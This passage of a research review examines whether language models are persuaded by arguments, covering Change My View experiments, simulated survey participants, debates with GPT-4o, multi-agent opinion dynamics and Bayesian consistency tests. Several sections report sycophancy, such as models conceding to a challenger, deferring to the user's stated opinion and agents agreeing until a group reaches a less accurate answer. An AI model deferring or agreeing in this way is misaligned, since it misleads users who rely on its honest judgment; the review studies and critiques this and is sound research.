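Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 label each reply for appeals to reason, emotion and credibility. Replies that combined all three had the highest acceptance rates among both people (57%) and models (66%). Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded posters 42% of the time, but models 24% of the time on average. This gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain because only about 60 replies (1%) were of this kind, which gives the human figure a standard error of more than six percentage points.

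*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) reports that emotion made arguments more convincing more often than it made them less convincing, both for people and for most of the models tested. But the models' judgments of individual arguments didn't match people's well.

The evidence that models give too much weight to credibility is weaker. For most combinations that included an appeal to credibility, models accepted the reply more often than people did, but several models accepted most replies of any kind. When a reply appealed only to credibility, models accepted it 30% of the time and people 31%.

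Freeborn and colleagues sorted replies on the forum into ten finer strategies. Conceding a point was the best predictor of a delta, followed by showing empathy. Challenging the poster's assumptions and changing the subject predicted failure, and logical reasoning did too, but only weakly. These are correlations, and a poster who is already half persuaded may attract more conciliatory replies. Freeborn and colleagues didn't test which strategies persuade models, so we can't tell from their results whether conceding a point works on models as it seems to work on people.

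### Playing the poster or watching from outside

All eight models became more resistant when Chen and colleagues switched from the first-person version to the observer version. Gemini changed the most, accepting 80% of replies when playing the poster but predicting success for only 20% of the same replies as an observer. The switch did not make it better at telling winning replies from losing ones. Its agreement with the real posters was poor both times, with a kappa of about 0.09 as the poster and about 0.06 as an observer.

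People tend to show the opposite pattern, known as the third-person effect. They expect persuasive messages to influence other people more than themselves.

Chen and colleagues attribute the models' pattern to sycophancy, arguing that a model playing the poster faces the challenger directly and is under more pressure to concede. This is possible, but the observers' caution has a simpler explanation. Most posters on Change My View never award a delta, and a typical discussion has dozens of replies, so an observer who predicts failure will usually be right. The models weren't told that the researchers had chosen the replies so that half were winners, so predictions that look too resistant in the experiment would be reasonable on the real forum.

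The forum's rules also require posters to accept that they might be wrong, and posters tend to be young, English-speaking and politically engaged. Chen and colleagues kept only posts whose writers had awarded a delta. Their data therefore can't show whether models are easier or harder to persuade than people in general.

A model counts as resistant if it accepted fewer than half of the replies, so the resistant profiles don't contradict the argument uptake found in other experiments. Even GLM-4.7, the most resistant model in the first-person version, reported a changed view after 27% of the *losing* replies. That is a high rate for single forum comments, especially since the prompt described the model as holding the opposite view.

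The task also measures something different from uptake, which includes small shifts. If a model's support for a policy fell from 90% to 70% of its answers, that would be clear uptake, but the model could still accurately report that its view had not changed substantially. Chen and colleagues relied on such reports instead of measuring the models' opinions before and after each reply, a weakness shared by the 1979 capital punishment experiment. They also had no control with irrelevant replies, so it is unclear how many of the "yes" answers were due to the arguments.

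### Simulating 391 people

For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) collected new data under tighter control from 391 people in the UK, a sample representative of the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants rated their agreement with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). A random half saw each statement in a negated form, such as "There should be no Universal Basic Income."

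For each topic, participants then read three comments from Change My View that the researchers had chosen because they made sense on their own. Each topic had three possible sets, one mostly in favour, one mostly against and one more neutral, making 27 comments in total. After reading a set, participants rated the statement again and ranked the three comments by how convincing they were. This produced 1,173 pairs of ratings from before and after reading.

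Six models then simulated every participant individually. The prompt contained the person's real initial stance, the comments they had read, their age and other demographic details, their answers to a short personality test and their familiarity with the topic. The model had to predict the person's final stance and their ranking of the comments.

In the table, the mean difference is the simulated final stance minus the real one, in points on the five-point scale. Pohl and colleagues tested six models, so they counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0083. The last column compares how each person and their simulation ranked the comments. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and values near 0 mean no relation on average.

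| Model | Mean difference | p-value | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | <0.001 | −0.036 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.073 | 0.017 | −0.019 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.058 | 0.058 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.055 | 0.082 | −0.023 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.021 | 0.520 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.011 | 0.752 | −0.002 |

Five of the six models showed no significant bias in their average final stance, but none of them ranked the comments as people did.

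#### A matching average

The test of final stances checks only whether a model's errors average out to zero. A model that placed half of the participants a point too high and the other half a point too low would pass. When Pohl and colleagues compared the full distribution of final stances, all six models differed significantly from people. They claim in their abstract that Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 Mini can match the human distribution, but their tests support a match only in the average stance.

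Giving the models each person's initial stance made the average easier to match. Participants often kept their original answer, and the overall distribution changed little after they read the comments. A model could therefore come close to the average by repeating each person's initial stance, even if it couldn't predict how anyone reacted to an argument. A rule that predicts no change for anybody would be a useful baseline.

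The models changed the initial stance more often than people did, usually by smaller amounts, and most of them produced too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. Pohl and colleagues suggest that models trained to follow instructions may tend to change the stance when the prompt mentions that they can, but they did not test this. They also cite a study by Rieger and Roesler in which models adjusted their estimates toward advice far more readily than people did.

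Basic income shows how an average can hide such differences. Support fell by 0.43 points among people who saw the statement in favour and by 0.36 among those who saw the negated one, and the wording had no significant effect. In Gemini 3 Flash's simulations, the wording had a strong effect, with support falling by 0.54 points for the statement in favour but by only 0.05 for the negated one. Averaged over the two wordings, the shifts look fairly close, at about 0.3 points for Gemini and 0.4 for people.

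The models had no equivalent of the initial stance to guide their rankings. Each model tended to favour the same comments whichever person it was simulating, while people disagreed about which were best. This makes the near-zero agreement between people and models weaker evidence against the models. If people's rankings depend mostly on personal taste, two people might agree no better than a person and a model, and agreement between people would be the fair standard. The personal details in the prompt probably couldn't have helped much, because demographics and personality had little relation to how people's opinions changed. Pohl and colleagues tried removing those details for three models, and it made no consistent difference to the final stances.

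#### Without the real starting point

Pohl and colleagues also had the models generate each person's initial stance from the demographic details, personality scores and topic familiarity. All six models produced initial stances that differed significantly from the real ones, with too few strong opinions. The models then read the comments and updated the stances they had generated. Every model's average final stance differed significantly from the human one, even for the models that had done well before.

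The earlier match therefore depended on information the participants had supplied. This is a problem for simulations of online debate, in which artificial users often start with random or invented opinions and then influence one another over many rounds. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which small errors in each round give the next round a less realistic starting point. They tested only one round, so they predicted this drift but did not observe it.

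Some of the observed agreement may also come from memory, because the comments are public and the models may have seen them during training along with other users' reactions. That would make the simulations look more human than they would on new arguments.

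## Conversations, peer opinions and groups of models

The experiments so far mostly put a fixed set of arguments in a prompt. In a conversation, the other side can respond to the model's answers, as a second message did in Kaur's multi-turn version. In a group, the model receives messages from several speakers. Models' stated opinions shift in these settings too, but the shift is harder to attribute to the arguments because a model may also be returning to its baseline, following the majority, or agreeing with whatever statement is being discussed.

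### Debating with a chatbot

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 US adults and gave each of them one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children. They assigned participants at random to three groups:

- The control group read one statement against their own view and could search the web.
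- The standard group debated with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against their view. They had to continue for at least ten minutes and send at least five messages.
- The personalized group did the same, but GPT-4o also received their demographic details, a short self-description, their views on related questions and their initial opinion.

Participants rated their agreement before and after the conversation. GPT-4o also produced a rating at the end, based on it. The table shows the average change in either direction on a five-point scale, and the average gap between person and chatbot.

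| Group | Change in people | Change in GPT-4o | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.75 | – | – | – |
| Standard | 0.87 | 1.19 | 3.46 | 1.71 |
| Personalized | 0.93 | 1.48 | 3.54 | 1.65 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's opinions changed substantially while people's barely shifted, but the claim about people is too strong. Their test compares people who debated with people who read an opposing statement, so it shows only that a debate changed ratings about as much as a short text did. People also moved in a consistent direction, toward the chatbot. In the standard group, the gap narrowed by 1.75 points, and GPT-4o's changes can account for at most 1.19, so participants moved by at least 0.56 points on average. The same calculation gives about 0.4 points for the personalized group.

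On average, GPT-4o moved toward the middle of the scale without changing sides, but it had been assigned its starting position. The initial gap between it and the participant averaged about 3.5 points out of a possible 4, so GPT-4o began at or near the end of the scale and could hardly move except toward the participant. It might have been persuaded, or it might have gradually stopped playing a role that didn't match its baseline. Asking GPT-4o for a rating after a conversation in which nobody disagreed with it would help separate these explanations.

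Personalization may have increased the shift, as Jiang and colleagues claim, but the difference between the two chatbots is only 0.29 points, with a standard error of about 0.17, so it could easily have arisen by chance.

#### Which messages preceded a change

Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to sort the participants' messages into ten persuasion strategies and to judge whether the chatbot's stance changed from one reply to the next. The chatbot changed its stance after 41% of messages that used a logical appeal, 40% of those with an emotional appeal and 40% of those with a personal story. These rates are practically identical, although the abstract singles out personal stories as the most likely to trigger a change.

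They also need a comparison with messages that used no strategy. If GPT-4o's stance changed after 40% of those too, the strategies made no difference. The labels are also uncertain. Human reviewers agreed with about 90% of GPT-4.1's judgments on stance changes, but its labels for strategies scored only 73%. In one example, a participant said a school requirement had led them to love volunteering, and GPT-4o replied that the story showed how a requirement can "spark a passion for volunteering". GPT-4.1 counted this as a change of stance, although a polite debater might say the same without conceding anything.

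Both sides changed position less often as the conversations went on. The share of turns with a change fell by about 1.6 percentage points per turn for people and 1.1 for the chatbot, and after turn 20 both mostly kept their positions. Part of this decline could be due to which participants kept talking. They only had to send five messages, so those who sent more than 20 may have been unusually stubborn, or may have been debating a chatbot that had already made all the concessions it was going to make.

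### Seeing what other people think

A prompt can also contain other people's opinions without any attempt to persuade the model. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026, a team that overlaps with Pate and colleagues) used 12 open models to rerun an experiment in which people rated statements about immigration and about oil and fuel, saw other participants' answers, and could then revise their ratings. Each model simulated 341 of the participants, given their demographic and personality profiles and the answers each person had seen. Every participant had completed three rounds, giving 1,023 cases per model.

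Their measure of social influence is a Spearman correlation between two numbers:

- the peers' average initial rating minus one's own initial rating;
- one's own revised rating minus one's own initial rating.

Someone who starts at 1 on the scale of 0 to 4, sees peers averaging 3, and moves to 2 has a gap of +2 and a change of +1. The correlation between gap and change is high if people tend to move up when their peers are above them and down when their peers are below. It measures how consistently ratings move toward the peers' average, but not how far.

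The correlation was about 0.32 for people. The six models without a reasoning stage averaged 0.47, ranging from 0.34 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.55 for Llama 3.2 3B. The six reasoning models averaged 0.37, or 0.45 without Qwen3 4B, which scored −0.02. Eleven of the 12 models scored higher than people, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of them. On average, models also changed their ratings more than people did.

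Moving toward a peer's rating because of the rating itself is conformity. This may be sensible when the peers are likely to know something, but it doesn't involve weighing arguments. The experiment can't isolate conformity because the prompt also contained each peer's reasons, and a model that ignored the ratings and adopted the reasons would also produce a positive correlation. Showing only ratings in one condition and only reasons in another would separate the two effects.

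Chance could also inflate the correlation, because the initial rating is subtracted from both the peers' average and the second rating. Suppose a rater ignores the peers and picks a second rating at random. If the first rating was unusually low, the peers' average and the second rating will probably both be higher, so the rater appears to follow the peers. If the peers' average hardly varied, purely random answers would give a correlation of about 0.7. Proma and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1.2, which makes answers more random than usual, though the second prompt reminded each model of its first rating. Asking for a second rating without showing any peers would reveal how much of the correlation comes from this effect.

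The statements were also factual claims, and two thirds of them were false. This makes the results weaker evidence about political opinions, and the same limitation applies to the studies that tested factual corrections on people.

### Groups of models that argue

Researchers who want to study public opinion without recruiting participants often have copies of a model argue with one another. Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, found that such groups consistently drifted toward agreement with the statement they were discussing.

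*Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* describes groups of 140 agents, each a copy of Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B with an assigned opinion. The agents discussed the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same after all its parts are replaced over time. The puzzle has no accepted answer that the models could default to. In one version, the agents discussed the statement that it was still the same ship, and in the other, that it was completely different.

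Cau and colleagues simulated a group of agents, 20 of which started at each of seven positions, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. In each random pairing, one agent argued for its position, and the other accepted, rejected or ignored the argument, changing its opinion by at most one step. Each run had 30 rounds of 140 pairings, and they repeated the simulation ten times.

Mistral groups ended up agreeing with whichever statement they were given, whether it said the ship was the same or different. If the better arguments had decided the outcome, the groups should have reached the same answer to the puzzle both times. Llama groups also came to agree that the ship was the same, but most of their agents ended up mildly disagreeing with the statement that it was different. Those two results are consistent, so Llama may have been leaning toward one answer.

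The drift occurred because agents accepted arguments more often from some partners than from others. Mistral agents accepted more than 60% of arguments from partners who agreed with the statement more than they did, but as few as 20% from partners who agreed with it less. The difference was smaller for Llama agents.

In an earlier preprint by Cau and colleagues, from February 2025, 101 of the 140 agents started out strongly disagreeing with the statement, and the rest disagreed or mildly disagreed. Since agents argue for their own positions, none argued in favour at first. Llama groups stayed in disagreement, but Mistral groups drifted into agreement. The Mistral agents' first moves towards agreement went against the arguments they had heard, so argument uptake can't explain them.

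#### Agreeing with whom?

The February preprint attributes the drift to sycophancy. The published version rejects that explanation because agents didn't agree with every partner. This rules out indiscriminate deference to the partner, but not deference to whoever posed the statement. Each discussion began with a question about what the agent thought of the statement, and an agent inclined to please the questioner might agree with it and resist partners who attacked it.

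The manuscript also tests for sycophancy with a simplified simulation in which agents always accept their partner's view. Most of these agents ended up strongly disagreeing, unlike the real agents. This is puzzling, because a rule that always moves an agent toward its partner favors neither end of the scale, so opinions that start evenly spread should move toward the middle. Something else in the simulation must have pushed opinions toward disagreement, which makes it a poor test of sycophancy.

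#### Fallacies

Cau and colleagues also conclude that fallacious arguments significantly influenced the agents. An automatic classifier labelled about 20% of the arguments in the simulations as fallacious, often because they were irrelevant to the conclusion or relied on someone's credibility. After receiving one, Llama agents changed their opinion 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the starting opinions and the statement. Mistral agents did so 54% to 61% of the time.

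Agents also changed their opinions often after other arguments, so these figures don't show what effect the fallacies had. That would require a comparison with sound arguments from partners at the same distance. The count also includes any one-step change, which could be a step away from the argument. Cau and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Payandeh and colleagues that did compare the two, and found that GPT-4 agreed with flawed arguments 67% of the time, more often than with sound ones.

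### Why a bias toward agreement matters

Models that tend to agree with the statement may not appear to follow arguments equally in either direction, because this tendency adds to the effect of supporting arguments and hides part of the effect of opposing ones. A general rise in ratings, which may explain Llama 3.2's results in Kaur's experiment, would do the same. An experiment that tested only supporting arguments would therefore overestimate how much arguments influence models, and one that tested only opposing arguments might find almost no influence.

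Researchers can present arguments for both sides of a statement, and they can also reverse the statement so that the arguments that supported it now oppose it. If a model agrees both that abortion should be legal and that it should not be, its answer depends partly on the wording rather than the issue. This bias matters more in a group of models than in a single prompt, because a small bias in each exchange can accumulate over thousands of exchanges.

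In *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026) measured this tendency alongside other influences. They had pairs of agents argue for five rounds about 12 statements, such as "Climate change is an important issue to address" and "Pizza is better than sushi". They assigned each agent a starting position by giving it a passage of reasoning. After every round, they asked each agent for its opinion of the statement and of the statement's negation, and did not keep these questions in the agent's memory.

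They then fitted a statistical model that divides each change of opinion into four influences, plus random variation:

- interaction, the pull toward the partner's opinion;
- topic bias, the pull toward the model's usual stance on the topic;
- agreement bias, the pull toward agreeing with the statement however it is phrased;
- anchoring bias, the pull toward the opinion of the agent that started the discussion.

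Agreement bias differed sharply between models. It was about as strong as interaction or topic bias in Llama, moderate in Mixtral and in DolphinMixtral, a version of Mixtral with altered alignment, close to zero in GPT-4o and Grok, and negative in Qwen. Braun's models leaned toward "no" on questions about legal texts, which is further evidence that language models don't all tend to agree. The Ship of Theseus result therefore shouldn't be generalized from two small models to all others.

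Topic bias was usually the strongest influence. The agents' opinions tended to converge on one point whatever positions they were assigned, and that point was often close to the answer the model gave without an assigned position. On questions with a scientific consensus, it was near the consensus. An agent told to dismiss climate change may appear persuaded by its partner when it is mostly returning to the model's default answer.

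Topic bias could explain some of GPT-4o's movement in Jiang and colleagues' debates, where it also started from an assigned stance, but probably not all of it. In GPT-4o and Grok, interaction tended to have a stronger effect than topic bias, although these two models also changed their opinions least overall. Interaction is not the same as argument uptake, because an agent could move toward its partner's position without giving any weight to the partner's reasons.

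### Groups that split

Groups of models can polarize instead of reaching agreement. Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, simulated networks of 1,000 agents discussing US party allegiance, gun control and an abortion ban. About 40% of agents started neutral. By the end, 22.5% were neutral on party allegiance, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control, and the rest had divided into left-leaning and right-leaning camps. The main simulations used ChatGPT, and other models, including Llama 3, gave comparable results.

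Two features of the design probably explain why these groups split when those of Cau and colleagues converged. The agents rated themselves on a left-to-right scale instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, so a bias toward agreement would have had little effect. They could also choose whom to talk to, and they increasingly chose agents in their own camp, until such exchanges made up between 48.5% and 88.3% of the total, depending on the issue. Each agent therefore heard mostly arguments from its own side, which can polarize a group even if every agent responds to arguments in the same way.

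The left-leaning camp was larger at first. To find out why, Piao and colleagues paired agents that already shared an opinion, so that neither had a reason to change sides. Right-leaning agents still occasionally switched to the left, but left-leaning agents never switched to the right. When the researchers made agents check their answers against their current opinion and rewrite any that were inconsistent, the two camps became about equal in size, and the groups still polarized.

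*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that when agents debate a question with a correct answer, sycophancy between them can end the discussion before they reach that answer, leaving the group less accurate than a single model.

### From answers to lasting shifts and choices

In Brockers and colleagues' experiment, the agents' opinions changed most in the first one or two rounds and little for the rest of the discussion. But the discussion lasted only five rounds, stayed on one topic and left all the arguments in the agents' memory. A harder test of whether such shifts last would follow the arguments with a long, unrelated task before asking for the opinion again, and compare the answer with one given after the same task but without the arguments.

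A changed answer may also have no effect on what a model does next. After revising their ratings, Proma and colleagues' simulated participants chose which peers to follow. People followed peers whose ratings were on average 0.95 points from their own initial rating. In seven of the nine models that completed this stage, the average distance was greater, at 1.00 to 1.60 points. These distances are measured from the ratings the models gave before seeing their peers, so a model that moved toward its peers and then followed those closest to its new opinion would also appear to choose distant ones. The greater distances therefore don't establish that the models' opinions had less influence on their choices. Measuring the distance from the revised rating would show whether the changed opinion guided the choice.

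In Piao and colleagues' networks, agents' choices matched their opinions: they increasingly talked to agents who shared them. However, those opinions were part of their instructions, so the agents may have been playing a consistent role.

In *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2025), models in a population exchanged views on whether an item should receive full, partial or no funding, instead of giving agreement ratings. Cisneros-Velarde found that the models tended to seek consensus with the other model, to be cautious about funding and to consider ethical concerns. The first tendency resembles the conformity in Proma and colleagues' experiment, and the other two could move a decision whatever the partner argued. A funding decision is closer to an action than a rating is, but these decisions were still answers in a simulation, and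 the models had no money to spend. To test whether arguments also affect what a model does, an experimenter could give it arguments about a policy, ask for its opinion, and then have it carry out a task that the policy affects, such as dividing a real budget.

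## Tests against Bayes' rule

A shift toward an argument might mean that a model is gullible, or that it is responding as it should. Telling these apart requires a standard for how far a reasonable reader would move. The usual one is Bayes' rule, which in odds form is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the reader's odds on a claim before seeing the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the reader's odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

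Suppose a reader thinks it 60% likely that school uniforms reduce bullying, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A survey then finds less bullying in schools with uniforms, and the reader considers this result twice as likely if uniforms work as if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the odds double to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Evidence that is equally likely either way leaves the odds unchanged.

Bayes' rule applies to claims that are true or false. "School uniforms should be mandatory" may not be one, because two people can agree on every effect of uniforms and still disagree about whether to require them. Most of the tests below therefore use factual claims or forecasts.

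Many of the experiments on arguments report the share of answers on each side, but Bayes' rule needs the probability the model assigns to the claim, which can be very different. A model that puts a claim at 55% and always gives the likelier answer will say "yes" every time, then switch entirely to "no" if an argument lowers its estimate to 45%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's complete swings on historic statues in MILLSTONE could therefore reflect either a large change in its estimate or a tiny one.

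### Why arguments are harder to score than observations

Unlike a survey result, an argument often gives a reader no new information. Suppose a reader is undecided about whether school uniforms reduce bullying, at odds of 1 to 1, and then hears that uniforms hide differences in family income. The reader finds this convincing enough to triple the odds, which raises the estimate to 75%. A month later, the reader sees the same argument in an essay. Because the reader has already counted it, the likelihood ratio is now about 1 and the estimate should stay at 75%. Tripling the odds again would raise it to 90%, and doing so after a third reading would raise it to 96%, although the reader has learned nothing since the first.

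Language models have often already seen the arguments they are given in a prompt. The models in MILLSTONE, for example, had probably seen most of its published arguments in training. Under a strict application of Bayes' rule, repeating those arguments should barely change the models' opinions.

It can arguably be reasonable for a model to change its estimate after reading an argument that contains no new facts. Bayes' rule assumes a reader who has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know, and no real reader has. An argument can connect two familiar facts for the first time, as a proof does. An experimenter could test whether this explains a shift by asking a model to list the considerations on both sides, asking for its estimate, and then presenting one of the arguments it had just listed. A shift in the estimate would be hard to justify, because the model had already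 stated that argument before giving its estimate.

One-sided arguments are also weaker evidence when someone selected them than when they were drawn at random. Suppose 70% of arguments about a claim support it if it is true, and 30% if it is false. If a reader sees three randomly drawn arguments and all support the claim, the likelihood ratio is (0.7 / 0.3)³, or about 12.7, which raises an undecided reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 93%. But suppose an advocate searched through 20 arguments for three supportive ones. The advocate would succeed almost every time if the claim were true, and 96% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.04, so the reader's confidence should rise only to 51%.

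This calculation uses only the direction of the arguments, but their quality also matters. If an advocate's three best points are weak, a reader can reasonably become less convinced of the advocate's position. Still, the right response depends heavily on how the arguments got into the prompt, which experimenters rarely tell the model. Without that information, it is also hard to tell whether the shift reflects sycophancy or the content of the arguments.

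### Updates that were too small

One way around these problems is to take the likelihoods from the model itself and check whether its probabilities fit together. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this with pretrained-only models from five families. In one of their examples, a speaker's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." They read three things from the probabilities the model assigns to words:

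- the prior, or how probable each author's name is before the evidence;
- the likelihood, or how probable the evidence is after a sentence that names each author;
- the posterior, or how probable each name is after the evidence.

These give two numbers for each pair of candidates:

expected update = log (likelihood given Austen / likelihood given Shakespeare)

observed update = log (posterior ratio) − log (prior ratio)

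The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between how much a model changes its opinion after seeing evidence and how much Bayes' rule predicts it should. The test calculates this correlation across 6,460 combinations of candidates, evidence and opening conversation. GPT-4o generated the material, which covers ten categories.

The table shows the smallest GPT-2 model and the largest listed model from each family. The slope is the average change in the observed update for each one-unit increase in the expected update.

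| Model | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 0.595 | 0.329 | 67.9% |
| Pythia | 12.00 | 0.681 | 0.396 | 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 10.31 | 0.688 | 0.352 | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

Larger models were more coherent, and the coefficient correlated at r = 0.906 with the logarithm of parameter count. But the coefficient is itself a correlation, so it ignores scale. A model whose updates were always a tenth of the size Bayes' rule requires would still score 1.

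The slope measures the size of a model's updates relative to those Bayes' rule implies. It was below 1 in every model, and the listed values ranged from 0.295 to 0.482. At those slopes, evidence that should have tripled the odds according to the model's own likelihoods multiplied them by only about 1.4 to 1.7.

Imran and colleagues say the reason for the shortfall is unclear. They found smaller slopes where the evidence was less probable text, and suspect that the evidence sentences were much less probable than the names. Noise probably contributes too. The slope equals the correlation between observed and expected updates multiplied by the spread of the observed updates relative to the expected ones. If the Qwen model's updates had varied as much as expected, its slope would still have been only 0.74. They varied about 65% as much, which lowers the slope to 0.48. Part of the shortfall therefore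 comes from scatter and part from updates that were too small.

The link with size may also depend on how consistency is measured. In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suggest this is because the earlier team measured errors, which can penalise models for confident predictions, instead of correlations.

### When the new information is someone's opinion

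In BASIL, Atwell and colleagues applied a similar check to chat models, but asked them to state probabilities. Besides comparing the user's influence with a third party's, they check whether the answers are coherent. They ask the model for the prior probability of an outcome X, for the probability of some evidence E if X is true, and for the probability of E if X is false. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior that the model *should* state:

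P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × P(not X)]

In a hypothetical example, a model gives an outcome a 40% probability. It gives the evidence a 60% probability of appearing if the outcome will occur and 30% if it won't. Its posterior should be 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18), or 57%. If it gives 70%, it has over-updated by 13 points.

The table gives results from asking models directly for a probability, averaged over predictions about how conversations end, moral judgments and judgments of what is culturally acceptable. Shifts are in log-odds. The last column is the root-mean-square gap between the stated and implied posteriors when the prompt contained no opinion.

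| Model | Shift from a third party | Extra shift from the user | Gap with no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

If both models started at 50%, the extra effect of an opinion coming from the user rather than a named stranger would move Llama 3.2 1B to 76% and GPT-4o mini to 52%. GPT-4o mini made about four fifths of its total shift when the opinion came from the stranger, which looks more like treating an opinion as evidence than deferring to the user.

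The models' probabilities were inconsistent with Bayes' rule even when nobody had expressed an opinion, with typical gaps of 20 to 45 percentage points. Adding the user's view changed these gaps by only −3 to +6 points. Social pressure was therefore a minor source of error compared with the inconsistency already present.

Atwell and colleagues also report that the user's opinion increased the error when a model had already over-updated and usually reduced it when the model had under-updated. This result is mostly arithmetic, because they compare cases in which the answer moved toward the user's view, and an answer that is already too high becomes more wrong if it rises further. Their measure of error also keeps the same target when an opinion enters the prompt, although the target should change if the opinion provides any evidence.

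Training can reduce the gap between the user and the third party. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the 600 answers that best fitted Bayes' rule, which narrowed the gap largely by making the model follow the third party too. The user's extra effect fell from 1.16 to 0.12, while the third party's effect rose from −0.04 to 0.66.

### Fifty facts about health and lifespan

In one test, GPT-4o seems to update too much, whereas Imran and colleagues found updates that were too small. In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built a system that searches datasets for results that would surprise a language model, which requires measuring the model's beliefs before and after it sees a result. In a February 2026 addition to the paper, they explain why they don't let the model do the updating.

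GPT-4o gave the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" a probability of 0.96. Agarwal and colleagues then showed it 25 facts that supported the hypothesis and 25 that contradicted it, and the probability fell to 0.51. Their explicit Bayesian update gave 0.74. They conclude that GPT-4o ignored its prior completely.

In odds form, 0.96 is 24 to 1. Suppose each supporting fact doubles the odds and each contrary fact halves them. After all 50, the odds are

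24 × 2²⁵ × (1/2)²⁵ = 24

and the probability is still 0.96. The result is the same for any strength of fact, as long as the two sides are equally strong and the facts are independent. By this reasoning 0.51 is much too low, but so is 0.74.

#### Where 0.74 comes from

Agarwal and colleagues' method asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the "true" answers. They start from a Beta(1,1) distribution, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average of the prior is then

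(1 + "true" answers) / (2 + n)

They ask another n times with the evidence in the prompt, and pool the two rounds:

(1 + "true" answers before + "true" answers after) / (2 + 2n)

They used n = 30 in their main experiments with GPT-4o but don't give n for this test. If each round had 30 answers, averages of 0.96 and 0.51 would pool to about 46/62, or 0.74, which matches their figure.

0.74 is roughly the midpoint between GPT-4o's two answers because both rounds contained the same number of questions. The number of facts has no direct effect, so two facts or two thousand would give the same 0.74 if GPT-4o still answered 0.51. The February addition also introduces a weight for the evidence, and doubling it would lower the result to 0.67.

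#### Reading the facts as a poll

This kind of pooling suits a rate, such as how often a coin lands heads. One could also apply it directly to the facts, by asking what share of all facts about health and lifespan support the hypothesis. Seeing 25 out of 50 is then good evidence that the share is near half, and how far the estimate falls depends on how many facts the prior is worth:

| Weight of the prior | Estimate after 25 for and 25 against |
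|---|---|
| 2 facts | 0.52 |
| 32 facts | 0.68 |
| 1,000 facts | 0.94 |

The weight of 32 corresponds to Agarwal and colleagues' prior with n = 30. GPT-4o's answer of 0.51 is close to what someone would give if they treated the facts as a poll and counted their earlier view as two facts.

However, the share of supporting facts is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, and the researchers chose the even split. If the facts had been a random sample of research findings, the split would have been informative. Suppose 80% of findings would support the hypothesis if it were true and 50% if it were false. An even split among 50 findings would then be about 70,000 times more likely if the hypothesis were false, so the probability of the hypothesis should fall almost to zero. The correct final answer under Bayes' rule can be near 0.96 or near 0, depending on how the facts were collected.

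GPT-4o may also have set its prior aside because of how the question was worded. The system's standard prompt, which Agarwal and colleagues may have used here, tells the model to judge the hypothesis "based on the available evidence from prior experiments". They report only one hypothesis, so the evidence of overwriting would be much stronger if claims that started at, say, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 all ended near 0.5 after the model read balanced facts about them. In Pate and colleagues' study, the models that became more favourable to drilling and less favourable to the DREAM Act after reading both sides may have done something similar to GPT-4o.

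### Order effects

For a reader who follows Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the final odds, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, using transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They split each trial into pieces of evidence and revealed them over three rounds. The prosecution order put the evidence most favourable to conviction first, and the defence order put it last. After each round, the model decided whether to convict.

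All six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, convicted more often in the prosecution order, even when Cheng and colleagues told them to update by Bayes' rule. The researchers call this a primacy bias, meaning that the models give early evidence too much weight.

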